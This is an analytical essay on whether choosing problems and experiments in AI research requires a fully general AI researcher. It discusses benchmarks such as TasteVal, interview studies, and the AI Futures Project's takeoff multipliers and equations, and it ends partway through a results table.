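# Whether research taste and experiment selection require a general AI researcher

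## What research taste is and what the dispute is about

Research taste is the skill of choosing problems to work on, choosing and designing experiments, and drawing the right conclusions from the results. Scientists in many fields use the term loosely for good judgement. It now matters to AI forecasters too, because AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Some observers take this as a sign that fully automated AI research is on the way, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Whether they are right depends partly on whether AI systems can also exercise research taste.

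The dispute is about what kind of AI system research taste and experiment selection require. Some forecasters think they require a general AI researcher, meaning a system that can do the whole job of a human AI researcher, including choosing its own problems and measures of success. Others think a much more limited system would be enough, or that a few people can keep supplying the judgement themselves.

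### The research loop

Most AI research is experimental. Nobody can work out on paper whether a change to a language model's training data will improve the model, so researchers test the change on a small scale and use the result to decide what to try next.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research taste, includes a sample task that shows the steps in choosing and running experiments. A researcher must pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, then train a small language model on them. The score is the model's average prediction error on clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. It isn't obvious whether that would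 help or waste training tokens, or how strictly to filter a pool full of cookie notices, spam and machine translations. So the researcher proposes an experiment (repeat the Zulu text three times, say, and drop very short pages), writes the code that builds the selection, trains the model, checks the error in each language and proposes another experiment. The goal, a small model equally good in nine languages, was chosen before the task began.

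Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, found much the same cycle when he interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI. They described moving back and forth between creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A bug or strange result partway through building an experiment starts a smaller cycle of hypotheses and tests within the larger one. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modelled on the US government's database of occupations, divides the work into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

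Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are very important, but their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time. Coding and debugging take up most of the day. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging, and the two most optimistic thought that by the end of that period AI agents would build experiments from a plain-language description.

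Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that it can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers' use of coding agents grew in every category of research work between January and August 2026, but that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. That small fraction is weaker evidence of poor planning than it appears, because planning takes up little of a human researcher's time too. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue is stronger evidence.

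### Implementation and the parts of taste

It helps to fix some terms. *Implementation* is writing the code for an experiment, running it and monitoring it. Taste covers the decisions around that work, and it has three parts:

- *Problem choice* is deciding which questions are worth working on at all. In the web-text example, this is the decision to want a small nine-language model in the first place.
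- *Experiment selection* is deciding which experiment to run next, given a problem. Should the next run test the Zulu repetition or the spam filter?
- *Interpretation* is deciding what a result means. A slightly lower error might come from the new filter, or from the accident of which documents the model met in which order.

*TastyBench* (Parv Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to test language models for taste, distinguishes strategic taste, which is problem choice, from tactical taste, which covers both experiment selection and interpretation. Jaffe and Sherburn use the three-way division, but their benchmark provides a fixed problem and so doesn't test problem choice.

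One reason to separate selecting experiments from choosing problems is that feedback on experiments comes sooner. A training run on a small model gives an answer in hours or days. It may take months to learn whether a problem deserved a year of a team's attention, and there may never be a number that settles it. A person or a machine can therefore get far more practice at selecting experiments than at choosing problems.

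It is less clear how far taste can be separated from implementation. One of Owen's interviewees doubted that automated coding would help research much, because in really new work, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision it forces on you is "part of what's necessary in order to do good research". If so, a researcher who delegates all the code loses some of the understanding that good judgement depends on. The separation is also a modelling choice. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes its forecast without treating research taste and software engineering as separate skills.

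Still, human laboratories routinely split choosing a research direction from planning the details. Owen observed that senior advisers tend to supply the direction and their juniors the detailed plans, and suggested that this might matter for automation. Anthropic describes a similar division among its own staff. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and find their own approach, and the most senior decide what the team should build next. So one person need not have every part of research taste. But it doesn't follow that a narrow tool could fill any of these roles, since even a junior researcher has general intelligence and can notice when an adviser's instruction makes no sense.

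### Why limited compute gives taste its value

Experiment selection matters mainly because experiments take time and computing power. Without those limits, the researcher with the web-text pool could try every filter and every mixture of languages and keep the best. Each trial uses *experiment compute*, the computing power available for running experiments, as distinct from the power used to train or serve a company's main model. Making code easier to write does not relax this limit. Anthropic says that carrying out the work now takes almost no human time but still takes compute, and OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

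Suppose one in 20 of Ana's experiments succeeds and one in 10 of Ben's does, and their successes are equally valuable. If each has enough compute for 100 experiments, Ana can expect 5 successes and Ben 10. To make up for Ben's better judgement, Ana would need to run 200. A researcher's *taste multiplier* is how many times as much progress they make as a reference researcher does with the same number of experiments, so Ben's multiplier relative to Ana is 2. If Ben also gets twice the compute, the two advantages multiply and he can expect 20 successes, four times Ana's 5.

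In symbols, expected progress is

$$P = N \times p \times v,$$

where $N$ is the number of experiments, $p$ the share that pay off and $v$ the average value of a success. Ben's multiplier is then

$$\frac{p_{\text{Ben}} \times v_{\text{Ben}}}{p_{\text{Ana}} \times v_{\text{Ana}}}.$$

Progress depends on the value of each success as well as the hit rate. If Ana works on better problems, so that each of her successes is worth three of Ben's, she makes one and a half times his progress from the same compute despite failing more often. Roughly, experiment selection raises the hit rate, $p$, and problem choice raises the value of each success, $v$. A test of taste that fixes the problem in advance will mostly measure $p$.

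The arithmetic also assumes that the hundredth experiment is worth as much as the first, which is rarely true. Jaffe and Sherburn instead define the multiplier by compute. If an expert needs 40 hours on a GPU (the kind of processor that trains AI models) to reach a score, and a model reaches it in 20, the model has twice the expert's taste. In their illustration, the model matches the expert's final result in half the compute, but after the full 40 hours its improvement over a weak starting solution is only 1.5 times the expert's. The same run therefore yields a multiplier of 2 if measured by compute saved, or 1.5 if measured by progress made. The two measures would agree in Ana and Ben's world, but they differ where returns diminish, so anyone claiming that a system has "twice the taste" needs to specify which one they mean.

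Jaffe and Sherburn's researchers have one GPU and run one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same hardware, not the same time on half the hardware. Running ten experiments in a row gives a researcher nine chances to learn from a result before choosing the next experiment, while running all ten at once gives none. A bigger cluster lets researchers run more experiments per round but doesn't give them more rounds, so doubling the hardware is a somewhat worse substitute for good judgement than the example of Ana and Ben suggests.

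### Narrow optimizers and general researchers

A *narrow optimizer* is a system that searches a predefined space for whatever scores best on a predefined measure. The standard example is AutoML, or automated machine learning, which Owen describes as the full automation of well-defined steps such as selecting a model and tuning its hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the model does not learn). Given the web-text task, such a system could keep testing learning rates and batch sizes, but it would remove cookie notices only if someone had already included a filter for them among the settings.

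A general AI researcher is at the other end, with many possible systems in between. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even that system is meant to work under human supervision, so whether it would be a general AI researcher in the sense used here depends on how much people still choose the problems.

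The dispute is further complicated because a general system can do a narrow job. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic calls this a miniature version of an experimental research loop. The goal and the measure are fixed, as they would be for a narrow optimizer, but the system doing the work is a general-purpose language model that can rewrite the code in ways nobody listed beforehand. Its success shows that general models are very good at this kind of job, but leaves open whether the job requires one.

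### Three meanings of "general"

People who say that taste needs a general system may mean any of three things.

They may mean *broad knowledge*. A good guess about the Zulu text draws on past results about training on repeated data, and on knowledge of how languages differ and what web pages look like. A system that has only seen learning rates and error figures has none of this knowledge.

They may mean *the ability to work without a given score*. The web-text task comes with a number to minimize, but frontier problems usually don't. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that researchers working on frontier problems mostly have to build their own measure of progress, which is often imperfect. For example, a researcher trying to make a model more honest has to decide what counts as more honest before optimizing for it.

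Or they may mean *autonomy over a whole project*, from the first question to the final conclusion, without human correction. Current systems' breadth of knowledge is well ahead of their autonomy. At OpenAI, over the six months to July 2026, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

A person or an AI system can have one of these abilities without the others. A language model that predicts which of two experiments will do better needs broad knowledge, but it does not have to set goals or run code. In a safety project that Anthropic describes, a team of Claude agents had considerable autonomy. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. An adviser could also have an excellent sense of which questions matter without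 ever running an experiment.

An argument for one meaning is therefore not an argument for the others. If taste depends on wide knowledge, that is a reason to include a large language model somewhere in the process, perhaps only as a source of predictions, but it does not follow that the model must choose the problems or run the project. Likewise, showing that someone has to work without a score does not show that a machine must do that work.

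### The four answers

The dispute involves four answers, which are not strictly exclusive, since one may be right about experiment selection and another about problem choice. Anthropic relies on more than one. It argues that most progress is incremental and depends largely on tools and resources, that progress would still compound if people kept setting directions, and that Claude's research judgement may well be improving.

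1. **A general researcher is needed:** once coding is cheap, judgement is the scarce input, and only a system that can do the whole job of a researcher can supply it.
2. **Cheap search replaces taste:** a system that can generate and test enough candidates will find the good ones without being any good at guessing them beforehand.
3. **Narrow predictors supply taste:** a model trained to estimate how experiments will turn out can pick the promising ones, without being able to do the rest of a researcher's job.
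4. **People supply taste and narrow tools do the rest:** a small number of human researchers can choose the problems and judge the results while automated systems carry out the work.

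## The case that judgement is the scarce input and needs a general researcher

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, have worked out much of this case. They co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. One of its supplements, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumes that a company already has a "superhuman coder", which does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. It then estimates how long it would take to get a "superhuman AI researcher", which does the same for a researcher's whole job and differs from the coder mostly in its research taste.

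Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Coding becomes nearly free.
2. Experiment compute and the time spent waiting for results do not.
3. Progress therefore depends on how much each experiment teaches.
4. Judging what an experiment will teach takes wide knowledge, and usually there is no ready score to judge by.
5. A narrow optimizer needs someone to give it a space to search and a score to maximize.
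6. So the judgement has to come from a general AI researcher.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue at length for the first three premises. They accept part of the fourth, since they agree that AI research takes a broad set of abilities. They don't argue for the fifth, which is true by the definition of a narrow optimizer. They come close to the conclusion mainly because their next milestone is a system that can do everything a researcher does.

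### Why judgement becomes scarce

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Their "selection" includes having ideas and interpreting results, so it is close to research taste as a whole.

They describe a typical month at an AI company. Most of the compute goes to one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does one small run a week, with tiny runs in between to debug its code, and while one team is coding, another team's experiments use the GPUs. If coding became 100 times faster, the weekly run would still take as long, and the team would still have to discuss the result and agree on what to try next.

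Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with five spent on coding, four on running the experiment and one on thinking. If coding becomes 100 times faster, the cycle shortens to 5.05 days, so research goes about twice as fast, and further improvements in coding speed add almost nothing.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the real gain would be about fivefold, because superhuman coders would also get more out of the same compute. Coding agents can check every experiment for bugs beforehand, watch it as it runs and stop it once the answer is clear. They also make it worthwhile to lend all the GPUs to one team. At present, a team given all of the company's compute instead of 20% might work only 1.5 times as fast, since the GPUs would sit idle while it wrote code. With superhuman coders, it might work five times as fast. The second premise is therefore a matter of degree.

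Others dispute how tightly compute limits progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that thinking can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists have found for similar trade-offs in other fields. It also presents the sceptic's view that past a certain point extra AI workers would just be waiting for compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises a point in the sceptic's favour, that some innovations pay off only at large scale, though it calls the evidence shaky. Judgement is valuable either way, because even if thinking can replace compute, much of that thinking will consist of working out which runs to skip.

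The third premise faces an objection from Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. According to the objection, if implementation takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, improvements elsewhere can at most double progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better selection makes each experiment more valuable even if the research cycle gets no shorter. In the AI Futures Project's later forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), gains in coding likewise matter less and less as experiment compute runs short.

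### From scarcity to generality

These three premises show that good judgement would be very valuable, but not who or what will supply it. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's own main scenario, elite human scientists stay in charge after superhuman coders arrive, managing large teams of AI agents that carry out their research vision. This is the fourth answer to the dispute, in which people supply the taste. An outcome predictor that raised the hit rate would fit these premises just as well.

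The case for generality therefore begins with the fourth premise. Suppose a team changes its training data and the model improves more slowly than expected. The new data may be bad or contain thousands of duplicate documents, the learning rate may no longer suit it, or the code that splits text into tokens may have a bug. Each possibility takes a day to test. Deciding which to test first draws on knowledge of optimization, the team's own software and what has gone wrong for other people. No score measures how much the team would learn from each test, and the team never finds out what the skipped tests would have revealed.

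Erdil and Barnett argue that automating AI research would take such a broad set of abilities that it might come after the automation of most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who discuss this argument alongside Epoch AI's modelling, agree about the breadth but expect AI research to be automated early, because companies have the strongest incentive to automate it, the data is easy to get and the work is cognitive. But both sides are talking about the whole job, and a job can require broad abilities even if many of the decisions within it do not. Their agreement is therefore more relevant to full automation than to experiment selection.

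The conclusion also does not follow from the fifth premise, because ruling out narrow optimizers still leaves people and systems that fall between a narrow optimizer and a general researcher. Someone who accepts all five premises could still propose that a person list the possible causes of the slow training, a language model estimate how likely each one is, and a simple program schedule the tests. Rejecting that arrangement requires a reason to think it would do much worse than a single system handling everything.

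### Why taste might be harder to train than coding

Companies can train a model to code by letting it attempt a task and running tests on the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research taste to lag behind coding skill because there is less *ground truth* for taste, meaning a reliable record of the right answer. Code is plentiful and fairly easy to check, but it is harder to tell whether a piece of research contributed much to its field, and the answer may come late.

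They suggest some training exercises for taste. A model might manage a team of superhuman coders who have to replicate a paper or beat the best published result. It might predict the result of an experiment before it runs. If its training data ended six months ago, it might try to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. Some of these exercises are much easier to mark than others. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that coding is also hard to mark, since no test fully settles whether a program is secure, clean and faithful to what the scientist wanted. A company that has built a superhuman coder must already have dealt with some of this difficulty.

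They divide the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher into three cases, the second of which has two versions. The times in the table are for human researchers working without AI help or an increase in training compute.

| What the superhuman coder still lacks | Probability | Time to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: little or nothing | 15% | None |
| Case 2a: training in the missing skills, at no greater compute cost than the coder's | 25% | 2 years (range 1 to 4) |
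| Case 2b: training in the missing skills, at a much greater compute cost | 30% | About 5 years (range 2 to 15) |
| Case 3: a scientific advance in how AI systems learn | 30% | About 5 years (range 2 to 15) |

In the first case, an AI that becomes good at coding also acquires research taste. Perhaps great engineers and great scientists plan and notice that they are stuck in much the same way, and differ mainly in what they know. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines and the reverse, as a reason to distrust anyone's guess about which skill AI will acquire last.

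The second case, at 55% in total, is that the coder's training never taught it the missing skills. New exercises would fix this, but they could be expensive. Learning to direct a large project might require practising on large projects, with teams of agents doing the equivalent of years of human effort, compared with months for coding practice.

In the third case, better exercises aren't enough. Research may require learning from very few examples, which might depend on the system's basic design, or learning without relying on ground truth. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such an obstacle to take years, but not decades, to overcome.

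All these figures are guesses, and the authors say the forecast relies heavily on intuition. Once they account for help from AI systems, the median time for the whole step falls to about four months.

The cases support generality to different degrees. In the first, a system good enough to do all the coding turns out to have taste as well, so there would be little reason to build a narrow substitute. The second gives weaker support, because an exercise such as predicting experimental results could also be used to train a narrow predictor. The third gives the best reason to think that taste needs a different kind of learner, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider it less likely than the second. In the AI Futures Project's later forecast, Kokotajlo suggested that taste should also be improving significantly by the time autonomous agents speed up coding tenfold or a hundredfold.

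### Small causes, heavy tails and the "Tastularity"

Another argument concerns how far research taste could exceed the human level. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a comment in an online discussion of AI progress, guesses that the very best human researchers learn about ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile. The distribution of this ability has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a bell curve, and it shows no sign of a limit. Yet the causes of the difference seem tiny, since the two groups have almost the same brain size, genes and amount of experience.

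If tiny causes have such large effects, the author reasons, a vastly larger human population would contain people with similar brains and at least ten times the taste of today's best. AI designers can also vary size, experience and architecture far more than human biology does. It would be a surprising coincidence if the best living researchers were close to the limit of possible taste.

The "Tastularity" is a possible feedback loop in which an AI system with excellent taste does research that doubles its own taste, then uses the improved taste to double it again. If each doubling takes less time than the last, progress accelerates even if nothing else improves. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits within two years. The process would slow once taste approached its limits or new ideas became too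 hard to find. The AI Futures Project included this loop in its later model as a "taste-only singularity", but with the model's median settings the loop does not speed up.

Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar argument about headroom and call it highly speculative. They guess that a thousand or a million Earths would produce someone with about ten times the taste of today's best researcher. Their firmest claim is that the best person observed so far is probably not exactly at the upper limit of taste.

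That modest claim is plausible, but the inference from small causes is weaker, because researchers differ in more than their brains. Those with a strong reputation may get better colleagues, more compute and first choice of problems, so a small early advantage could grow for reasons that have little to do with taste.

The headroom argument is a reason to want artificial taste, but even if AI could far exceed human taste, it doesn't follow that only a general researcher could do so. The best chess programs can only play chess, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves observe that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study for billions of years without matching them.

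### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern Branwen's older essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* comes closer to explaining why the system that draws conclusions should also choose the experiments. Branwen was responding to a proposal to make AI safer by building only "tool" AIs, which answer questions and leave all action to people. Branwen argues that "agent" AIs, which act for themselves, would outperform tools even at answering questions, because agents can choose what to compute and which data to gather.

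Suppose training becomes unstable above some learning rate, and a researcher wants to locate that point to within a thousandth of the possible range. With settings picked at random, this takes on the order of a thousand runs. If each run tests the midpoint of the remaining range, ten runs are enough, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Branwen cites similar theoretical results for *active learning*, in which a system selects the data it will learn most from. In a simple problem, the number of examples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ falls from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Optimal experiment design, a field of statistics, also directs measurements to whatever is most uncertain.

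Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. An agent can choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. He says the proof requires that the agent have enough data to learn when acting isn't worthwhile and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by exploring. When experiments are scarce, that condition may be hard to meet.

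However, an agent in Branwen's sense need not be general. The midpoint rule takes a few lines of code. His examples include programs that tune hyperparameters, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing system that went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. In each of these examples, people had set the goal and the scoring method. Branwen's argument is a good reason to let the system that picks experiments see each result before picking the next, but not to let it choose its own problems.

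He has a separate economic argument against keeping people in the loop. If a person causes half the delay in a process, no improvement in the machine can make the process more than twice as fast. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the human partners once chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

For AI research, the strength of this argument depends on how long experiments take. Slow experiments make judgement more valuable, but they also give people time to supply it. If a training run lasts a week, a person can spend an afternoon thinking about the result without causing much delay. But if agents finish thousands of small runs a day, nobody can read them all.

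### Whether taste carries over to new problems

Would an AI system with excellent taste in training language models also have good taste in biology, or even in next year's training methods? Lifland thinks taste is the key skill in research and is relatively domain-general, though expertise helps. He and Kokotajlo also expect many of the skills of a system that is extremely good at AI research to transfer to other fields.

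The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut thinks of research taste as a learned sense of which experiments will yield the most valuable information. People develop it by observing experiments directly or by learning about them from textbooks and experts. Some general habits, such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty, carry over between fields. But nobody is born knowing which tests will be informative about a new material, and experts who change fields usually have to learn the new one before they contribute much.

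Sourbut compares taste to a stock of capital, which loses value unless someone keeps adding to it. People forget, and the frontier of research moves away from the experience that shaped their intuitions. A simple formula for such a stock is

$$T_{\text{next}} = (1 - d)\,T + sN,$$

where $T$ is present taste, $N$ the number of experiments observed in a year, $s$ the amount learned from each and $d$ the share of taste that goes out of date. If these rates stay the same, taste settles at $sN/d$. A researcher who gains one unit from each of 100 experiments a year and loses a fifth of the stock will level off at 500 units. If the field speeds up so that half the stock goes out of date each year, the level falls to 200.

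This is a problem for the Tastularity, whose proponent imagines that a researcher with enough taste could infer the next design from existing results without new experiments. Sourbut argues that rapid progress would make taste go out of date sooner, and that replenishing it would take more experiments or a system that learned more from each one. He expects longer deliberation to help only a little until new results arrive. Training a model on all the existing lab notes and expert interviews would improve its taste only temporarily.

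AI systems might replenish the stock quickly, since many copies can share what each observes. Kokotajlo finds it especially plausible that current AI is limited in learning on the job and in learning from little data. But he thinks that learning from a fleet of deployed agents might make up for the difficulty with little data.

If Lifland is right, a narrow tool trained on the results of one subfield will pick up local facts but miss most of the skill, while a general system will bring the skill to each new subfield. If Sourbut is right, a narrow tool trained on a laboratory's own experiments could capture much of a specialist's knowledge there, but somebody would have to notice when it had gone out of date and retrain it on newer results. A general researcher's knowledge would go out of date too, so its advantage would be needing fewer experiments to catch up. Sourbut also notes that proposing,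 designing, running and interpreting experiments needn't all happen in one mind, although the work goes better when the parts fit together well.

One could measure the size of the disagreement by training a predictor on experiments up to a certain date and testing it on those from each of the following months. One could then compare how quickly its accuracy falls with how quickly a general model's falls when given the same records.

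## How takeoff models turn taste into a number

Takeoff models estimate how fast AI capability will grow once AI does much of AI research. To account for research taste, they need two numbers: how much faster a company would progress if it chose better experiments, and how quickly AI systems get better at choosing them. There is little data on either, yet a modest change in the second can turn a forecast of slowing progress into one of runaway acceleration.

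### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland published their first estimates in April 2025 and replaced them that December, so the April numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They gave each milestone a progress multiplier, which is how many weeks of software progress without AI help equal one week with it. The comparison holds training compute fixed.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Main source of the increase |
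|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | Fast coding keeps the GPUs busy and wastes less compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | All research work speeds up, and every worker is as good as the best |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | Taste far above the best human's |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | A further improvement, with diminishing returns |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the 25 in three ways. They first listed everything a superhuman researcher could add to a superhuman coder, such as designing better experiments and stopping them earlier, and multiplied the gains together. The result was 417, which they thought was too high.

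They then imagined every researcher working 30 times faster. The hardware would not speed up to match, so each researcher would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. From small polls they guessed that this would cut the rate of progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a gain of about 7. They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, and by roughly a half because copies share blind spots:

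$$7 \times 3 \times 2.5 \times 0.5 \approx 26.$$

Kokotajlo and Lifland's last estimate started from a survey of five current and former employees of frontier companies, who imagined 30 copies of each colleague working at 30 times the speed. The answers averaged about a fivefold speedup in overall AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because only about half of overall progress comes from software, and multiplied by 2.5 again to get roughly 25. They were surprised that this agreed so closely with the 26. But both calculations use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from their own small survey, so the agreement is weaker support than it appears.

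Most of the 25x multiplier comes from speed and numbers, and even the 2.5 includes both better engineering and better taste. Above that level, Kokotajlo and Lifland rely much more heavily on taste. Their survey suggested that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers, from experiment selection alone. They define a superintelligent researcher as two such jumps above the best human. Since $3.25^2$ is about 10, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. They guess this step would take humans 19 years without AI help, but with the multiplier rising along the way, their simulation covers it in about four months.

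They also assume that AI could eventually select experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best humans, which is nearly six more 3.25-fold jumps. They argue that the best people are probably not at the upper limit of taste. That is a decent reason to expect some room for improvement, but it supports a limit of 30 times human level about as well as one of 1,000 times.

### From coding and compute to research effort

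The AI Futures Project replaced these fixed multipliers with a set of equations in the AI Futures Model. Its central quantity is effective compute, $E$, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency:

$$E = C_{\text{train}} \times S.$$

If new algorithms let a company train an equally good model with half the compute, $S$ has doubled.

The first step combines coding labour, $L$, and experiment compute, $C$, into experiment throughput, $X$, which is roughly how much experimenting the company gets done:

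$$X = \left[\alpha\,(C^{0.65})^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,(L^{0.5})^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \approx -0.155.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the relative importance of the two inputs. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns, since twice as many coders working in parallel do not get twice as much done. The negative $\rho$ means that plenty of one input cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. As coding labour grows without limit, the term containing $L$ shrinks to zero and throughput approaches a ceiling set by compute. The height of this ceiling is very uncertain. The model's 90% range for the rate of research progress with infinite coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the normal rate.

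The second step gives each researcher a taste, $T$. Human taste follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.70. The factor for one standard deviation is

$$3.70^{1/3.1} \approx 1.5.$$

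Two standard deviations are worth about 2.3 times the median, and a doubling takes about 1.6.

Each tenfold increase in effective compute, $E$, moves an AI system up this scale by the same number of standard deviations. Its taste is therefore a power of effective compute, $T \propto E^m$, where $m$ is the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of $E$. AI systems replace every human they are better than, and the company's taste is the average over the remaining humans and the AI replacements. This average rises slowly at first, because AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and then faster as everybody comes to rely on AI.

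The third step multiplies taste by throughput to get research effort, and the fourth turns effort into better software:

$$R = T \times X, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} \times R.$$

The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste, and these improve the software further.

In these equations, research effort responds more to taste than to any other input. Doubling taste doubles research effort, but doubling experiment compute raises it by at most 57%, because $2^{0.65}$ is about 1.57. A company would need at least 2.9 times the compute to match a doubling of taste. This expresses the argument that judgement is scarce in numbers, but the result follows from the assumed exponents and isn't evidence for them.

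### When better taste is enough by itself

Suppose AI has taken over all of the research, and throughput and training compute stop growing. Taste is then the only input that can still improve. Dividing the software equation by $S$ gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

$$g = \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{-\beta} \times T \times X.$$

With training compute fixed, effective compute rises only as fast as software efficiency, so $T$ is proportional to $S^m$. Since $X$ is constant,

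$$g \propto S^{\,m-\beta}.$$

Growth speeds up as software improves if the effect of better taste ($m$) is larger than the increasing difficulty of finding ideas ($\beta$), and slows down if it is smaller.

The median values behind the December forecast were $m = 0.248$ and $\beta = 0.315$. When software efficiency doubles, the AI's taste improves by about 19%, but ideas become harder to find, which cuts progress by about 20%. Together, these effects lower the growth rate by about 5%. With $m = 0.4$, they would raise it by 6%.

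One can also compare how long successive doublings of taste take. Each doubling takes

$$2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. With the December medians this is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and there is no taste-only singularity. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the progress multiplier had taken about 0.7 times as long as the last. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to a slower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves.

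The uncertainty is large, though. In 38% of the December simulations successive doublings got faster, and 17% were at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*. Many simulations without a taste-only singularity still reached superintelligence within a few years, because in the full model compute keeps growing and coding automation helps a little. With Lifland's settings, superintelligence arrived a median of five years after an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. His own estimate was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half, after allowing for things the model leaves out, such as AI systems designing better chips and automating factories.

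### Newer settings

The model's settings have changed twice since then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of faster progress in agentic coding. The takeoff settings hardly changed.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reports that Lifland raised his estimates of how quickly AI taste improves and how far the best human researchers exceed the median because of early results from TasteVal. Halstead took the results into account when choosing his settings. Kokotajlo left his own settings unchanged because his slope was already higher than Lifland's and Halstead's. As of late November, the AI Futures Project had not published another timelines update.

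The table shows how the new settings change the taste-only loop if $\beta$ and everything else keep their December values. The slope sets how fast AI taste rises on the human scale, and $m$ is proportional to both the slope and the logarithm of the human spread.

| Settings | Taste slope | Best human researchers relative to median | Approximate $m$ | Length of each taste doubling relative to the last |
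|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

These forecasters fall on both sides of the dividing line, and the distance between them is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Their full simulations also vary $\beta$ and the other settings. In Kokotajlo's, a taste-only singularity happens about half the time.

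The August version also accounts for the time it takes to train new models. A company that discovers a better training method has to train a new model before it benefits, but the earlier version applied every software improvement immediately. Including this delay makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The condition $m > \beta$ ignores the delay, so it shows which way growth is heading but not the timing.

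### Putting in a measured rate

Until recently, every figure for the growth of AI taste came from judgement or indirect evidence, but TasteVal provides a measurement. Jaffe and Sherburn compared their compute multipliers with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the index. Kokotajlo's August settings imply a doubling about every 8 points.

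Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, kept the rest of Kokotajlo's settings and ran 10,000 simulations.

| Result | Kokotajlo's rate | TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
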